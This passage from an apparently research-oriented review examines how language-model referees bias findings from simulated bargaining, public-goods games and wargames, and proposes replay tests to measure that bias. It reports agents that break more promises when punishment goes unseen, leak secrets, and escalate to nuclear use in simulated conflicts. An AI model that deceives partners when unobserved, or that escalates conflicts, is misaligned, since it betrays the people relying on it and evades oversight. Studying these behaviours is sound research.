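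## Effects on findings about cooperation and deception

A referee usually has more information than any player. When two players bargain, the referee's prompt may contain both of their price limits and all of their secrets. The referee could bias the results by steering the players towards a deal that this information shows is possible, or by leaking one player's secret into what another observes. Most of the evidence for these effects comes from models that wrote dialogue or played characters, not from referees.

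### One writer for every part

The main experiment on this is now history, since its models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, are long out of date. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, simulated conversations between two characters with private goals, in three ways:

- Single writer: one model saw everything and wrote the whole conversation as a script.
- Separate agents: two agents took turns, and each saw only its own character's goal and secrets.
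- Mind readers: two agents took turns, and each also saw the other's goal and secrets.

The characters and the 90 scenarios came from Sotopia, a test of social skills. One scenario has two people haggle over a chair, and another has a tired driver ask a friend to take the wheel. Five pairs of characters played each scenario, which gave 450 simulations for each model in each setting. GPT-4 then scored how well the characters achieved their goals, from 0 to 10.

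| Model | Separate agents | Mind readers | Single writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |

The single writer did best with both GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Letting the agents see each other's private information closed about a third of their gap with the single writer for GPT-3.5 and almost nine tenths of it for Mixtral.

In one cooperative scenario, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a mutual friend. The single writer had access to both characters' lists of friends, so it had one ask the other about the mutual friend, Jacob. On average, the friend's name came up 13 per cent of the way through its conversations, compared with 39 per cent for separate agents. Mind readers scored about as well as the single writer, so access to both lists seems to explain the single writer's success.

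Zhou and colleagues found that 94 per cent of the single writer's negotiations ended in a sale, compared with 30 per cent for separate agents. Access to information doesn't explain the bargaining results, because mind readers could see each other's target prices but still scored significantly worse than the single writer. A mind reader still bargains for a good price for its own side, whereas the single writer represents neither side and can end the haggling at any point by making one character give way.

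A further test supports this explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on the single writer's scripts and then had it play as separate agents again. These agents closed 93 per cent of their deals even though they couldn't see each other's prices, apparently because they had learned the scripts' agreeable style. The same training barely helped them find mutual friends, which requires information that an agreeable style doesn't provide.

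The instructions and the scoring may both have biased the comparison. The agents' instructions listed reasons to leave a conversation, including losing patience, while the script writer's instructions only listed leaving as a possible action. This may explain some of the failed deals. GPT-4 also decided whether each negotiation had ended in a deal, and it may have scored the scripts higher because of their style, which human raters found more natural.

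A script writer also has more power than a referee, because it can make Bob accept nine coins, while a referee has to work with whatever Bob's agent writes. But many referees also voice shopkeepers, donors and voters, and they can decide what those characters do just as a script writer can. I therefore expect the bias towards agreement to be stronger when players deal with the referee's own characters than when they deal with each other.

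It can be hard to tell whether a published simulation used a single writer. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of a well-known 2023 simulation by Park and colleagues to learn that an early version had used something close to a single writer.

### Newer models and hidden information

Shangguan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Resonant Minds*, repeated the comparison on Sotopia scenarios. The single writer again did better on goals, but it was worse at keeping secrets. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-3.5 was slightly worse at keeping secrets as a single writer, and Mixtral was slightly better. Shangguan and colleagues also built agents that infer their partner's beliefs and intentions before replying, and these beat the single writer on some measures of dialogue quality. The agents reasoned with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

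Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested much newer models on a narrower question, whether a model that sees a hidden fact can keep it out of a character's dialogue. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. When a companion asks what they said, the character should not know, but the model voicing the character can read Spanish.

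Each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Zhang calculated the score by taking the share of replies that named a fact from their own scene and subtracting the share that named one from the twin, so that lucky guesses cancel out. A score of 100 points means every reply used the hidden fact.

Eleven open-weight models had an average leakage score of 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know, and 72 for speech marked as inaudible. When asked separately, most of the models correctly stated what the character could hear or understand. In scenes where they answered the language question correctly, their leakage score was still 68.

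Most proprietary models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never scored above 1 point, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below 10. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 26 points in the basic language test, but only 3 with more reasoning effort. A strong model can evidently keep a secret, though sometimes only with a particular prompt format. Changing how the prompt presented the scene, the character and the question raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for unheard speech from 0 to 21 points.

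The leaks also affected what characters did. In a test of four open models, characters chose between two places to search, and changing the hidden fact moved their choices by 49 to 63 points. If a referee has the same problem when it decides where a guard looks for a thief, the guard will find the thief unusually often, and this will look like luck to the researcher.

Asking the models to write as the scene's author, a role closer to a referee's, reduced the leak only a little. Showing them only what the character could observe stopped it. A referee needs the full state to make a ruling, so its information can be limited this way only when it is writing what each player observes.

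A referee can also lose information it needs. In *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) ran Concordia's game master on GPT-4o-mini in 200 short scenes about characters with different beliefs. In one scene, only one of two people knows that a window handle is broken. The game master summarised each action as an event, then used the summary to work out the effects on each character. Sometimes the summary left out what a character believed, and the effects no longer made sense. When GPT-4o-mini rated the coherence of these effects, its average scores were no higher than 2.11 out of 5. The model is small and old, and it rated its own output, though two people checked the ratings. But the fault matters for findings about deception, because a lie works by changing what someone believes.

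Players, as well as the referee, can leak hidden information. *SocialGym* (2026) includes a game called Chameleon, in which one player doesn't know a secret word and the others should avoid revealing it. A game engine processed the moves, yet the players who knew the word said it openly in 68 per cent of games with GPT-5-mini and 96 per cent with GPT-4o. Code can block some leaks. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026), software kept each player's private information separate and standardised every action before the others saw it, and no hidden role leaked in 11,724 decisions.

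### What a referee decides about a lie

Suppose Alice is running for mayor against Bob and falsely tells Bob's donors that he has dropped out. The referee has to decide whether the donors notice the lie, whether Bob or the newspaper hears about it, and what Alice loses if it comes out. A study of deception might mistake these rulings for facts about the simulated world.

The action Alice submits to the referee probably also labels the claim as a lie, as in "I falsely tell the donors that Bob has withdrawn." If the referee copies "falsely" into what the donors observe, the lie fails for a reason unrelated to Alice's skill or the donors' judgement.

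A small change in how often lies fail can reverse a finding. Say a successful lie earns g coins, an exposed one costs c coins, and the referee exposes lies with probability q. The average gain from lying is then

(1 − q)·g − q·c

and lying pays only if q is less than g/(g + c). With a gain of 10 coins and a cost of 30, the limit is 25 per cent. A referee that exposes 20 per cent of lies makes each lie worth 2 coins on average, while one that exposes 40 per cent makes it cost 6. With the first referee, a researcher might report that deception pays among AI agents, and with the second that honesty wins. If the players learn from experience, they will also lie less under the second referee, so even the amount of deception will depend on it.

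### Judged and computed deception

Researchers can avoid some of these rulings by measuring deception with code. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, using a game where five players each receive 20 tokens per round and choose how many to put into a shared pool. Code multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token contributed returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.32 to the player who contributed it.

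Players can announce what they plan to give, and a promise counts as deceptive if it differs from the actual contribution by more than 5 tokens or more than 25 per cent of the promised amount. The prompt requires the message and the contribution in the same reply, so a player can't change its contribution after reading the others' messages.

Code can read explicit promises such as "15 tokens", but GPT-4o-mini has to interpret vague ones such as "do my part". It decides whether the player means a high, medium or low contribution, and the study treats these as about 17.5, 11 and 3.5 tokens. If it labels a promise medium and the player gives 8 tokens, the player counts as deceptive, because 8 is more than 25 per cent below 11. The measure is less reliable for vague promises, and Seyedin and colleagues acknowledge that they add noise.

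Some versions of the game have a manager, who is also a player and can punish others. The manager's model chooses whom to punish, but code removes three tokens from the target for every token the manager uses and controls who finds out about the punishment. When everyone could see the punishments, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3 broke no promises. When the punished player wasn't told who was responsible and no other player saw the punishment, they broke 2.0, 2.4 and 4.3 per cent of their promises, respectively. Qwen Plus broke about 21 per cent in both conditions.

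These are small differences from a few runs, and the study gives no margins of error. If they are real, who sees a punishment affects how honest some models are. In a freely refereed simulation, the referee would decide who sees it, perhaps differently each time.

Judged and computed measures can also detect different things. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, a study of negotiating agents, used GPT-4 to judge whether the players' answers revealed private information. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) later added a check in code for players who failed to separate their private notes from their public answer. The code reliably finds these formatting mistakes, but it would miss a player who announced its lowest price in a well-formatted sentence. A judge model could catch that, though it might also mistake an honest hint for a leak. Code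 works best when the deception is a gap between two recorded quantities, but much of what people call deception, such as a misleading half-truth, doesn't take that form.

### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that is the largest published test of cooperation under a Concordia game master. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for five kinds of scenario: haggling over fruit, organising a strike, choosing a pub with friends, negotiating an alliance between villages, and a reality show built around games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters.

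The game master decided what the players' actions did and what each player observed. A "language model-based reward model" then scored the agents on the outcomes. Model judgement therefore affected both the events and the scores. Code had some role too, since the organisers used each scenario's theoretical minimum and maximum scores to put all results on a scale from 0 to 1. The contest's public software should show how much of each payoff was computed by code.

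The average agent scored 0.426, and only five did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Smith and colleagues conclude that current agents struggle to cooperate in unfamiliar situations, especially when they have to persuade others or enforce norms. They also found that the best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion.

This second finding is hard to interpret because the game master also read what the agents wrote. An agent that argues well might persuade the other villagers, or it might persuade the game master, which decides whether the villagers agree. The contest doesn't separate these two explanations, and if the second is right, the ranking would partly reflect how lenient the game master was with each agent.

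Measuring cooperation again with a different referee but the same players and scenarios would help show how much the referee affects the results. The contest came close to doing this by accident. Some entrants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through, which disrupted the baselines they used to track their agents. But this may have changed the model behind the players as well as the one behind the game master. Dizaji's comparison of game masters with different aims has a similar problem. A test that changed only the referee would be cheap to run with the contest's public scenarios.

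### Cooperation without a referee

Models also differ greatly in how much they cooperate when fixed payoffs leave nothing for a referee to decide. In Seyedin and colleagues' game without a manager or messages, Claude contributed something in 100 per cent of rounds, GPT-4o in 99.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96, DeepSeek V3 in 64, Grok in 16 and Qwen in none. (By this measure, giving a single token counts as cooperating.)

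These rates differed in a second experiment in the same paper, under a condition that appears to be identical (groups of one model, with no manager and no messages). Gemini cooperated in 55.5 per cent of rounds instead of 96, and Grok in 4.5 per cent instead of 16. Each figure comes from only a few games, so a researcher who saw a similar change after replacing a referee could easily mistakenly attribute it to the new referee.

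In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, everyone risks losing whatever they have left. The risk varies between games, and when it is zero, contributing only wastes money. The table shows groups of six copies of the same model.

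| Model | Units given at zero risk | Units given at zero risk, after a neutral prompt that states the player's goal | Games that reached the target, all risk levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% |

Four of the five models paid to prevent a disaster that couldn't happen. Three of those four mostly stopped when given a more neutral prompt with a sentence saying that only their own final payoff mattered. Neutral wording without that sentence made little difference. So the instructions to the players can change cooperation as much as any referee could.

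*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) also reports markedly different levels of cooperation when nine open-weight models played a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs on a network of 625 players. The closest match to an earlier experiment on people was a Llama 4 model, which cooperated 29 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people. Its players also differed from one another less than half as much as people did.

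A referee therefore can't be the only reason that simulated societies differ in how much they cooperate. But none of these games had a referee, so they don't show that referees have little effect. If a researcher replaces a model that serves as both players and referee, and cooperation rises, the new players may be more cooperative, the new referee may favor cooperators more, or both.

In Huynh and colleagues' game, a small change can also alter a group's result. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the 120-unit target, usually exactly. When a Qwen player replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups reached it, largely because Qwen tended to give nothing in the last round. If a referee wrongly rejected one two-unit contribution from a group on course for exactly 120, that group would also miss the target.

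## Effects on findings about conflict and policy

In a simulated war, the referee may decide almost every outcome, whereas a deal between bargaining players requires each side to accept it. A player can order a missile strike on a ship, but the referee decides whether the ship sinks. If no player represents the other side's government or public, the referee also decides whether they retaliate or back down.

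Tests of policy are especially hard to interpret when the referee decides how a rival responds. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether sanctions make a rival withdraw its troops, and no player represents the rival. The referee gives withdrawal a 60 per cent chance with sanctions and a 40 per cent chance without. After 1,000 runs with sanctions and 1,000 without, the researcher will find that sanctions raise the chance of withdrawal by about 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. If the true effect is 5 points, more runs won't correct the estimate. The researcher has measured the referee's estimate of the effect of sanctions, and could probably have got a similar answer by asking the model directly.

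Published simulations differ a good deal in how much they leave to the referee.

### War and peace in Snow Globe

In Snow Globe, the referee, called the control, turns the players' plans into a story. It can also write the opening crisis, choose the key players, invent plot developments and answer questions after the game, including what lesson to draw from it. One model can therefore create a crisis, determine its outcome and interpret the result.

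Hogan and Brennen tried the system on a dispute over a province between two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia. They told each leader either to avoid war at all costs (a "dove") or to pursue the country's aims even if that required starting a war (a "hawk"). Each game had a single move covering one year. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 games between two doves, 4 of 20 with a dove leading Azuristan and a hawk leading Crimsonia, and 14 of 20 between two hawks.

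The rise from 1 to 4 could be due to chance, but the rise from 4 to 14 is too large for that. Hogan and Brennen conclude that repeated games can show how leaders' personalities affect outcomes, but warn against trusting the raw frequencies.

Those frequencies depend on both how often the leaders planned to fight and how often the referee turned their plans into a war. In the six of 20 games between hawks that stayed peaceful, the leaders may have held back, or the referee may have decided that a threat worked. Even the one war between doves is ambiguous, because Hogan and Brennen say that a common fault of the referee is to invent new plans for the players. Each game contains only one ruling, so a researcher could check this by reading 60 pairs of plans next to their outcomes.

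### The referee in the escalation study

The referee had a much smaller role in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an influential study of simulated conflict. In each run, eight copies of one model governed eight nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a fixed list, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The study tested five models, all now long out of date, in three scenarios with ten runs each. All five showed some form of escalation, and in rare cases the nations used nuclear weapons.

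Code determined how each action changed a nation's military capacity, economy and other variables. The escalation score was based on the actions the players chose, which earned from −2 points for a de-escalating action to 60 for a nuclear one. The referee, called the world model, only wrote a short summary of the consequences, mostly about relations between the nations. Players read this summary before choosing their next actions, so the referee could affect the score only by influencing those choices.

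The world model was always GPT-3.5 at temperature 0, whichever model governed the nations. (One passage in the published version names GPT-4, but the description of the world model and a footnote about its cost both name GPT-3.5.) Rivera and colleagues tested robustness with seven changes to the players' side, such as removing their goals or messages, but never varied the world model.

They argue instead that the world model has "little room to bias the course of the game" and that replacing it with humans would make no significant difference. They didn't test either claim, but the design gives some support to the first.

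The preprint of *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* includes the world model's instructions, which encourage it to be creative, forbid it to mention uncertainty, and tell it to present its predictions "as if these consequences happened as you predicted". The preprint also includes two days of play, in which the world model mostly repeats the players' actions and so has little influence. But it sometimes adds guesses, which are reasonable but which the players read as facts. On the first day, Red tried to open peace talks with Pink. According to the list of actions, the other nation may ignore such an offer, and Pink took no action towards Red that day, yet the world model wrote that the two had started formal negotiations. On the second day, it wrote that tensions between Purple and Orange remained high, although Purple had offered talks and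 Orange had taken no action against Purple.

The referee can't be the only cause of this finding. Average escalation scores were already above zero after the first turn, before the players had read any of the world model's summaries. This may be partly due to the scoring, which adds 4 points for an act of posturing but subtracts only 2 for a de-escalating action. Every group's average rose from start to end, and the referee may have contributed, but most of the increases weren't statistically significant.

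The largest increase came from GPT-3.5, whose score in the neutral scenario rose from 10.15 to 26.02. GPT-3.5 was also the only player that received summaries written by its own model. This may be a coincidence, and rerunning the same nations with a different world model would help show whether it is.

One of the seven robustness tests comes close to measuring the referee's influence. It hid the record of past actions, so players learned about earlier days only from the world model's summaries. The average escalation scores didn't change significantly. Showing players the actions and hiding the summaries would be more informative, but none of the tests did this.

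Policymakers received the finding with little of this detail. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), a brief on the study, explains that a separate model summarised the consequences, but doesn't name the model. The omission probably matters little for the main conclusion, that these models chose escalating actions. It would matter more if the brief had claimed that the nations' attacks worked.

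### Other explanations for escalation

A simulation can also run without a referee. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared OpenAI models with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. After the first move, every team learned that an AI-enabled weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, whatever the team had recommended. Because no ruling depended on the players' choices, the study provides no evidence about referees, but it does isolate the players' behavior. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

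Lamparth and colleagues also found that describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, whereas the difference between hawks and doves in Snow Globe was large. The referee might have caused this contrast, since it could turn a slightly more aggressive plan into a war. But the contrast might also have arisen because Snow Globe's players had explicit instructions about starting wars and wrote their own moves, while Lamparth and colleagues' players chose from a list.

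*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes another wargame in which AI players wrote their own moves. Two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. They avoided war in the original game, and again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the goals a game sets, while other writers they cite blame the models themselves or the coercive strategies in their training text. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim to have settled the question.

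They propose to settle this with a few hundred runs of a single model, varying the goals and whether players write their own moves or choose from a list. But changing the move format would also change the referee's job. Code can apply fixed effects to a listed action, but a referee has to judge what a freely written one achieves. If players escalated less when they wrote their own moves, the reason might be the format itself, or the referee might have let their compromises succeed.

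### Exercises with human players

In the US Army War College's Taiwan game, the faculty decided the large battles and a language model wrote the damage assessments. After one assault, the model estimated that China had lost about 70 per cent of two amphibious brigades in the southern landing, and that about one brigade held a northern beachhead at around 40 per cent of its original strength. It made these estimates after looking up the units in the scenario's handbook.

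The estimates could matter as much as the faculty's verdict, because a team that believes it has 40 per cent of a brigade left will presumably plan its next turn differently from one that believes it has 70 per cent.

Instructors edited the model's reports to remove invented facts. They also adjusted some outcomes to make students deal with a particular problem, such as recovering a disabled ship. These changes are sensible in a class, but they make the game poor evidence of how a real invasion would go. The organisers call the results "universally positive", which describes how satisfied people were. The class could have been just as useful with badly wrong loss figures. The groups also used different commercial models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, so similar plans could have received different damage reports.

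*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a George Mason University wargame from November 2025 in which ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen defence attachés and other military representatives from twelve NATO countries. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, in the Arctic. A human gamemaster supervised ChatGPT, which was a player rather than a referee. The exercise is still relevant to referees because many of them have to decide how a rival reacts when no player represents it.

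The participants and four outside experts on Russia judged whether the model's behaviour was plausible. They recognised its combination of legal claims, deniable operations and military pressure, but the experts found it too rational. The model never made a direct nuclear threat, for example, or acted disproportionately. Wolfe attributes this partly to the prompt, which penalised escalation, and partly to language models' tendency to give reasonable, consensus-style answers.

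A referee with the same habit could distort a policy test. If it always made Russia respond calmly, a firm NATO policy might look safer than it is. The players in Rivera and colleagues' study suggest the opposite risk, that a model voicing a rival might escalate too readily. Both tendencies seem to vary with the model and prompt, so a researcher can't correct for either without testing the particular model and prompt used.

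ChatGPT also made factual errors. It justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" with a 1974 treaty on safety at sea, until the Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty provides for no such zones. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't export to Poland. The treaty error reached the players even though the gamemaster checked the model's output for obvious mistakes. Errors in how the model played Russia are harder to catch, because no source records what Russia would have done about the drilling platform. Wolfe acknowledges that the accuracy of such behaviour is inherently difficult to validate.

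### One policy question in two worlds

A researcher can also put the same policy question to a model referee and to a rules engine. Dizaji came close to this with the AI-Economist and Concordia, which favoured different governing systems, but the two worlds differed in much more than the referee:

| | AI-Economist | Concordia |
|---|---|---|
| What settles actions | Code | The game master, a language model |
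| How players choose | They learn from a numerical reward | They consider what a person like them would do |
| Who sets taxes | A separate planner, which also learns from a reward | The game master |
| What Dizaji compared | Houses built relative to houses and skills traded | Numbers of houses built, houses traded and skills traded |
| Simulations behind each result | Two, with different aims for the planner | One |

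The difference in measures alone could produce a disagreement. If players build more houses but trade far more of them, the number built rises while the ratio of building to trading falls. The learning agents may also not have finished learning, since Dizaji could run only 5,000 time steps.

Even the comparison within Concordia changed the referee's role as well as the policy. Under the libertarian system, players decided how to invest their own taxes in wood, stone and iron. Under the mixed system, the game master counted their votes and invested the money accordingly. Under the utilitarian system, the game master chose the investments itself. Each step towards collective government gave the referee more power. If the players built more houses, the policy might have worked, or the game master might have invested well, or it might have ruled more generously on plans that depended on its own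 investments.

A cleaner experiment would have one model set taxes and investments and another make the rulings, then change only the referee. If the referee's results matched those of the AI-Economist's coded simulation, that still wouldn't prove either was right about real economies. The AI-Economist's rules are also someone's assumptions, although readers can find them in the code, unlike those of a referee model.

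Policies with known effects offer a more direct check. A researcher could take a policy already tested in a randomised trial, describe the situation to the referee with and without it, and compare the predicted effect with the measured one. A good record over many policies would be a reason to trust the referee on similar ones, though a single success would mean little. The referee would have to get the size of each effect right as well as its direction. If it correctly predicts that a grant helps small firms but overestimates the benefit threefold, a simulation could rank the grant above a better policy.

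The trials should also be newer than the model's training data, since otherwise the model may recall the published results. League and Dawson saw a similar problem in Napoleonic wargames, where France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of events in the game. A referee that repeats known history in this way would predict the results of famous policies well but could still be useless for new ones.

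In Diplomacy, GPT-6-Sol often predicted that changing orders would make a difference when it made none, and it overestimated how well plans would work when it had to imagine the opponents' moves. These errors give some reason for caution about new policy simulations, where the referee usually has to judge what difference a measure makes and imagine how most of the affected people would respond.

### Human and model umpires

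Wargamers disagree about whether models should make these rulings at all. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), all of the US Naval War College, argue for human umpires in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*. They say the reasoning is "transparent, debatable, and adjustable" when a person decides whether an aircraft carrier survives a missile attack, but people often accept a model's ruling without question because it looks precise. They also warn that players may try to beat the algorithm instead of their opponent, and learn the wrong lessons about war.

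Compton and colleagues would still use models to help the umpires. Simulations run before the game can estimate the odds in common engagements, such as submarines against mines, and give the umpires a table to consult. Models can also work out which sensors detect which forces, because that depends mostly on physics. People would then rule on the questions where models have the least reliable data.

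Their objection covers all kinds of computer models, but the part about hidden assumptions applies less well to language models. A conventional combat simulation may hide its assumptions in its code, while a language model will explain its rulings in plain English and revise them if someone objects. However, the explanation may not be the real reason for the ruling. Wolfe found that ChatGPT's stated rationales tended to describe what a move accomplished, not why the model had chosen it over the alternatives. A referee that revises its rulings on request may also simply favor the player who argues best.

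League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, argue for using models as umpires. A researcher can specify exactly what information a model has, record every ruling, and run hundreds of games in hours, whereas human teams would need months to play dozens. They also point out that human adjudication teams introduce variation too, so critics should compare models with real umpires rather than perfect ones.

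Repeating a simulation doesn't remove a bias that every copy of the model shares. Different models may have different biases, so using several can expose some of them. To find a bias they all share, a researcher needs something outside the models to compare them with, such as a historical record, and no such record exists for nuclear war.

The two sides want partly different things from wargames. Compton and colleagues think wargames are valuable for showing how people respond when a plan fails, and reject the idea that wargames predict outcomes. For that purpose, a ruling only has to be plausible enough to give the players a hard decision. League and Dawson want experiments that compare conditions over many runs, where the result can simply reflect the umpire's errors. A human umpire would be too slow for most such experiments, but could check a sample of the model's rulings.

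Human umpires also shape findings. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which players represent governments and technology companies competing to develop advanced AI. The three facilitators who ran the games had helped design Intelligence Rising, and they later wrote the paper with a fourth author. They acknowledge "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions".

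Some of the facilitators' rulings bear directly on the paper's conclusions. They had to decide how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be, and they didn't all decide this the same way. The paper concludes that good futures almost always require rivals to coordinate. This may well be true, but facilitators who already believed it could have produced the same pattern by ruling that systems built in a race were unsafe. Many of the players worked in AI or were training to, so they may have shared the belief and acted on it.

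The facilitators' records can't easily separate these explanations. The facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, and they regularly exchanged lessons, so their judgements weren't independent. Each ran between 15 and 20 games, some jointly, which is enough to roughly compare how games ended under each facilitator, but not to isolate the facilitator's influence, because the groups of players also differed.

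## Measuring and limiting the referee's influence

A researcher with complete logs can test a referee without rerunning the simulation. As in Epstein's replay, the researcher keeps each action's die roll, changes one thing, and counts the outcomes that change. The logs must contain the player's text, everything the referee read, the roll and the ruling. If a simulation has no dice and the referee declares success or failure directly, the researcher can count changed declarations instead.

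### Replaying the rulings

| Test | What changes | What the share of changed outcomes must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing | Nothing, since this share is the noise floor |
| Another model | The referee | The mean of the two referees' noise floors |
| Reworded instructions | The referee's prompt | The mean of the noise floors under the two prompts |
| Reworded actions | The player's text | The mean of the noise floors under the two wordings |

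A little algebra shows why the mean is the right comparison. Take one action with its roll fixed. Suppose it succeeds in a share a of referee A's repeated rulings and a share b of referee B's. Two runs of A disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), two runs of B with probability 2b(1 − b), and a run of A disagrees with a run of B with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Subtracting the mean of the first two from the third leaves

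excess = (a − b)²

The excess is zero when the referees have the same tendencies, however erratic they are. When a referee is compared with a rulebook, the rulebook's floor is zero, so the mean of the two floors is half the referee's own floor, as in Epstein's correction.

Because the difference is squared, a small excess can correspond to a large disagreement. The excess of roughly 3 points that Epstein found between Opus and Gemini, if real, implies a typical difference of about 17 percentage points in how often the two would pass the same action on the same roll. The excess also doesn't show which way the outcomes changed, so the researcher should count failures turned into successes separately from successes turned into failures.

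Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning should not raise the share of changed outcomes above the floor. For comparison, Epstein made a large change to the instructions by switching from semi-rigid to free adjudication. This changed 13.8 per cent of Opus's outcomes against a mean floor of 9.4 per cent, and 12.7 per cent of Gemini's against 9.8 per cent. The difference for Gemini is too small to distinguish from zero.

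Chen and colleagues treat each player's statement as an intent plus a rhetorical style, and a researcher can use the same distinction to reword the actions. The researcher rewrites every logged action plainly, keeps all its facts and resources, and has someone else check that nothing of substance was lost. The researcher then compares how far the success rate falls in each experimental condition when the text is plain. If it falls 10 percentage points for players who talked first and doesn't fall for players who didn't talk, style accounts for 10 points of the gap between the two groups.

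Each variant needs its own repeat, so the four tests take seven new passes through the log. It is best to run them close together in time and record the model version and temperature. Actions from the same game resemble one another, so the margins of error should come from resampling whole games.

### Rerunning the simulation

Replays show which rulings change, but not how live players would have reacted to the new rulings. The last test therefore runs the whole simulation under two referees, with both experimental conditions under each. If letting players talk raises success by 12 points under one referee and 3 under the other, the size of the effect depends on the referee.

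The unit of analysis has to be the run, because rulings within a run influence one another. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) used 30 independent runs for each condition, each with its own random seed, and checked the results on other models. With two conditions and two referees, the same standard would take 120 runs. Even this may be too few to compare the gap between conditions under one referee with the gap under the other. The difference between the two gaps has a standard error about 1.4 times that of a single gap, so estimating it with the same precision takes twice as many runs for each combination of condition and referee.

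A researcher who can't do this can make a narrower claim. Ye and colleagues argue that claims from social simulations should be only as strong as the evidence for their robustness, and they propose an audit card for reporting that evidence. For example, a study with one referee could report what happened under that referee without claiming that talking helps in general.

*OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to a change of referee. It used language models to simulate the software behind professional jobs, such as hospital triage, and ranked AI agents by how well they completed tasks in the simulations. When the simulators were sufficiently capable, 85.7 per cent of pairs of agents kept the same order after a change of simulator, but about one pair in seven did not. GPT-5.2 ranked first as an agent but was the worst simulator, so researchers can't choose a referee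 by picking the model that scores best on other work.

### Code for whatever code can check

The most direct way to limit a referee's influence is to give it fewer decisions. Code can track money, votes, positions and who has received which message. The model then narrates the results and rules only on what the code can't settle.

Putting the rules in the prompt is a poor substitute for running them as code. In *EnvSimBench*, models usually mispredicted how the stored data would change, even when the prompt included the program's code.

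In *Gecko*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well code and models divide the work in a simulator that checks an AI agent's requests to software tools. Fixed rules caught every error of form, such as a missing value. A helper model then looked for errors of meaning, such as giving a company's name to a tool that needs its stock ticker. The three helper models, all small or old, caught 63 to 71 per cent of these. The simulator did substantially worse when Zhang and colleagues replaced all its parts with a single prompt.

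Epstein suggests the same split for grading and adds that researchers should publish the model's share of the score. If the score is a simple sum and the model decides 15 per cent of it, changing the model can move the total by at most 15 per cent. That could still reverse the order of two players with close scores.

The drawback of coded rules is the work of writing them. Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SIMMER*, built a coded kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects, which allow about 46,800 realistic interactions. GPT-5.4 extracted the actions and objects from online recipes and drafted their definitions, and people corrected both. A town with an election, a newspaper and a police force would need far more actions and objects, and there is no equivalent of recipes to extract them from.

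Code can also approve a change that has the right form but is wrong. *Orchestrated Reality* (2026) proposes a design in which a model suggests changes to the world's records, code checks that they fit a fixed format, and the player reads a narration. This check would reject "several" as a bank balance, but it would not reject an unfair fine. The paper leaves a study with human players to future work.

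The narration can still contradict the records. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) includes a test for this in which a model plays a suspicious, exploit-seeking player who sees only the visible events and tries to provoke contradictions. Running the test for a few hundred turns before the main experiment would take little compute.

### Outcomes written in advance

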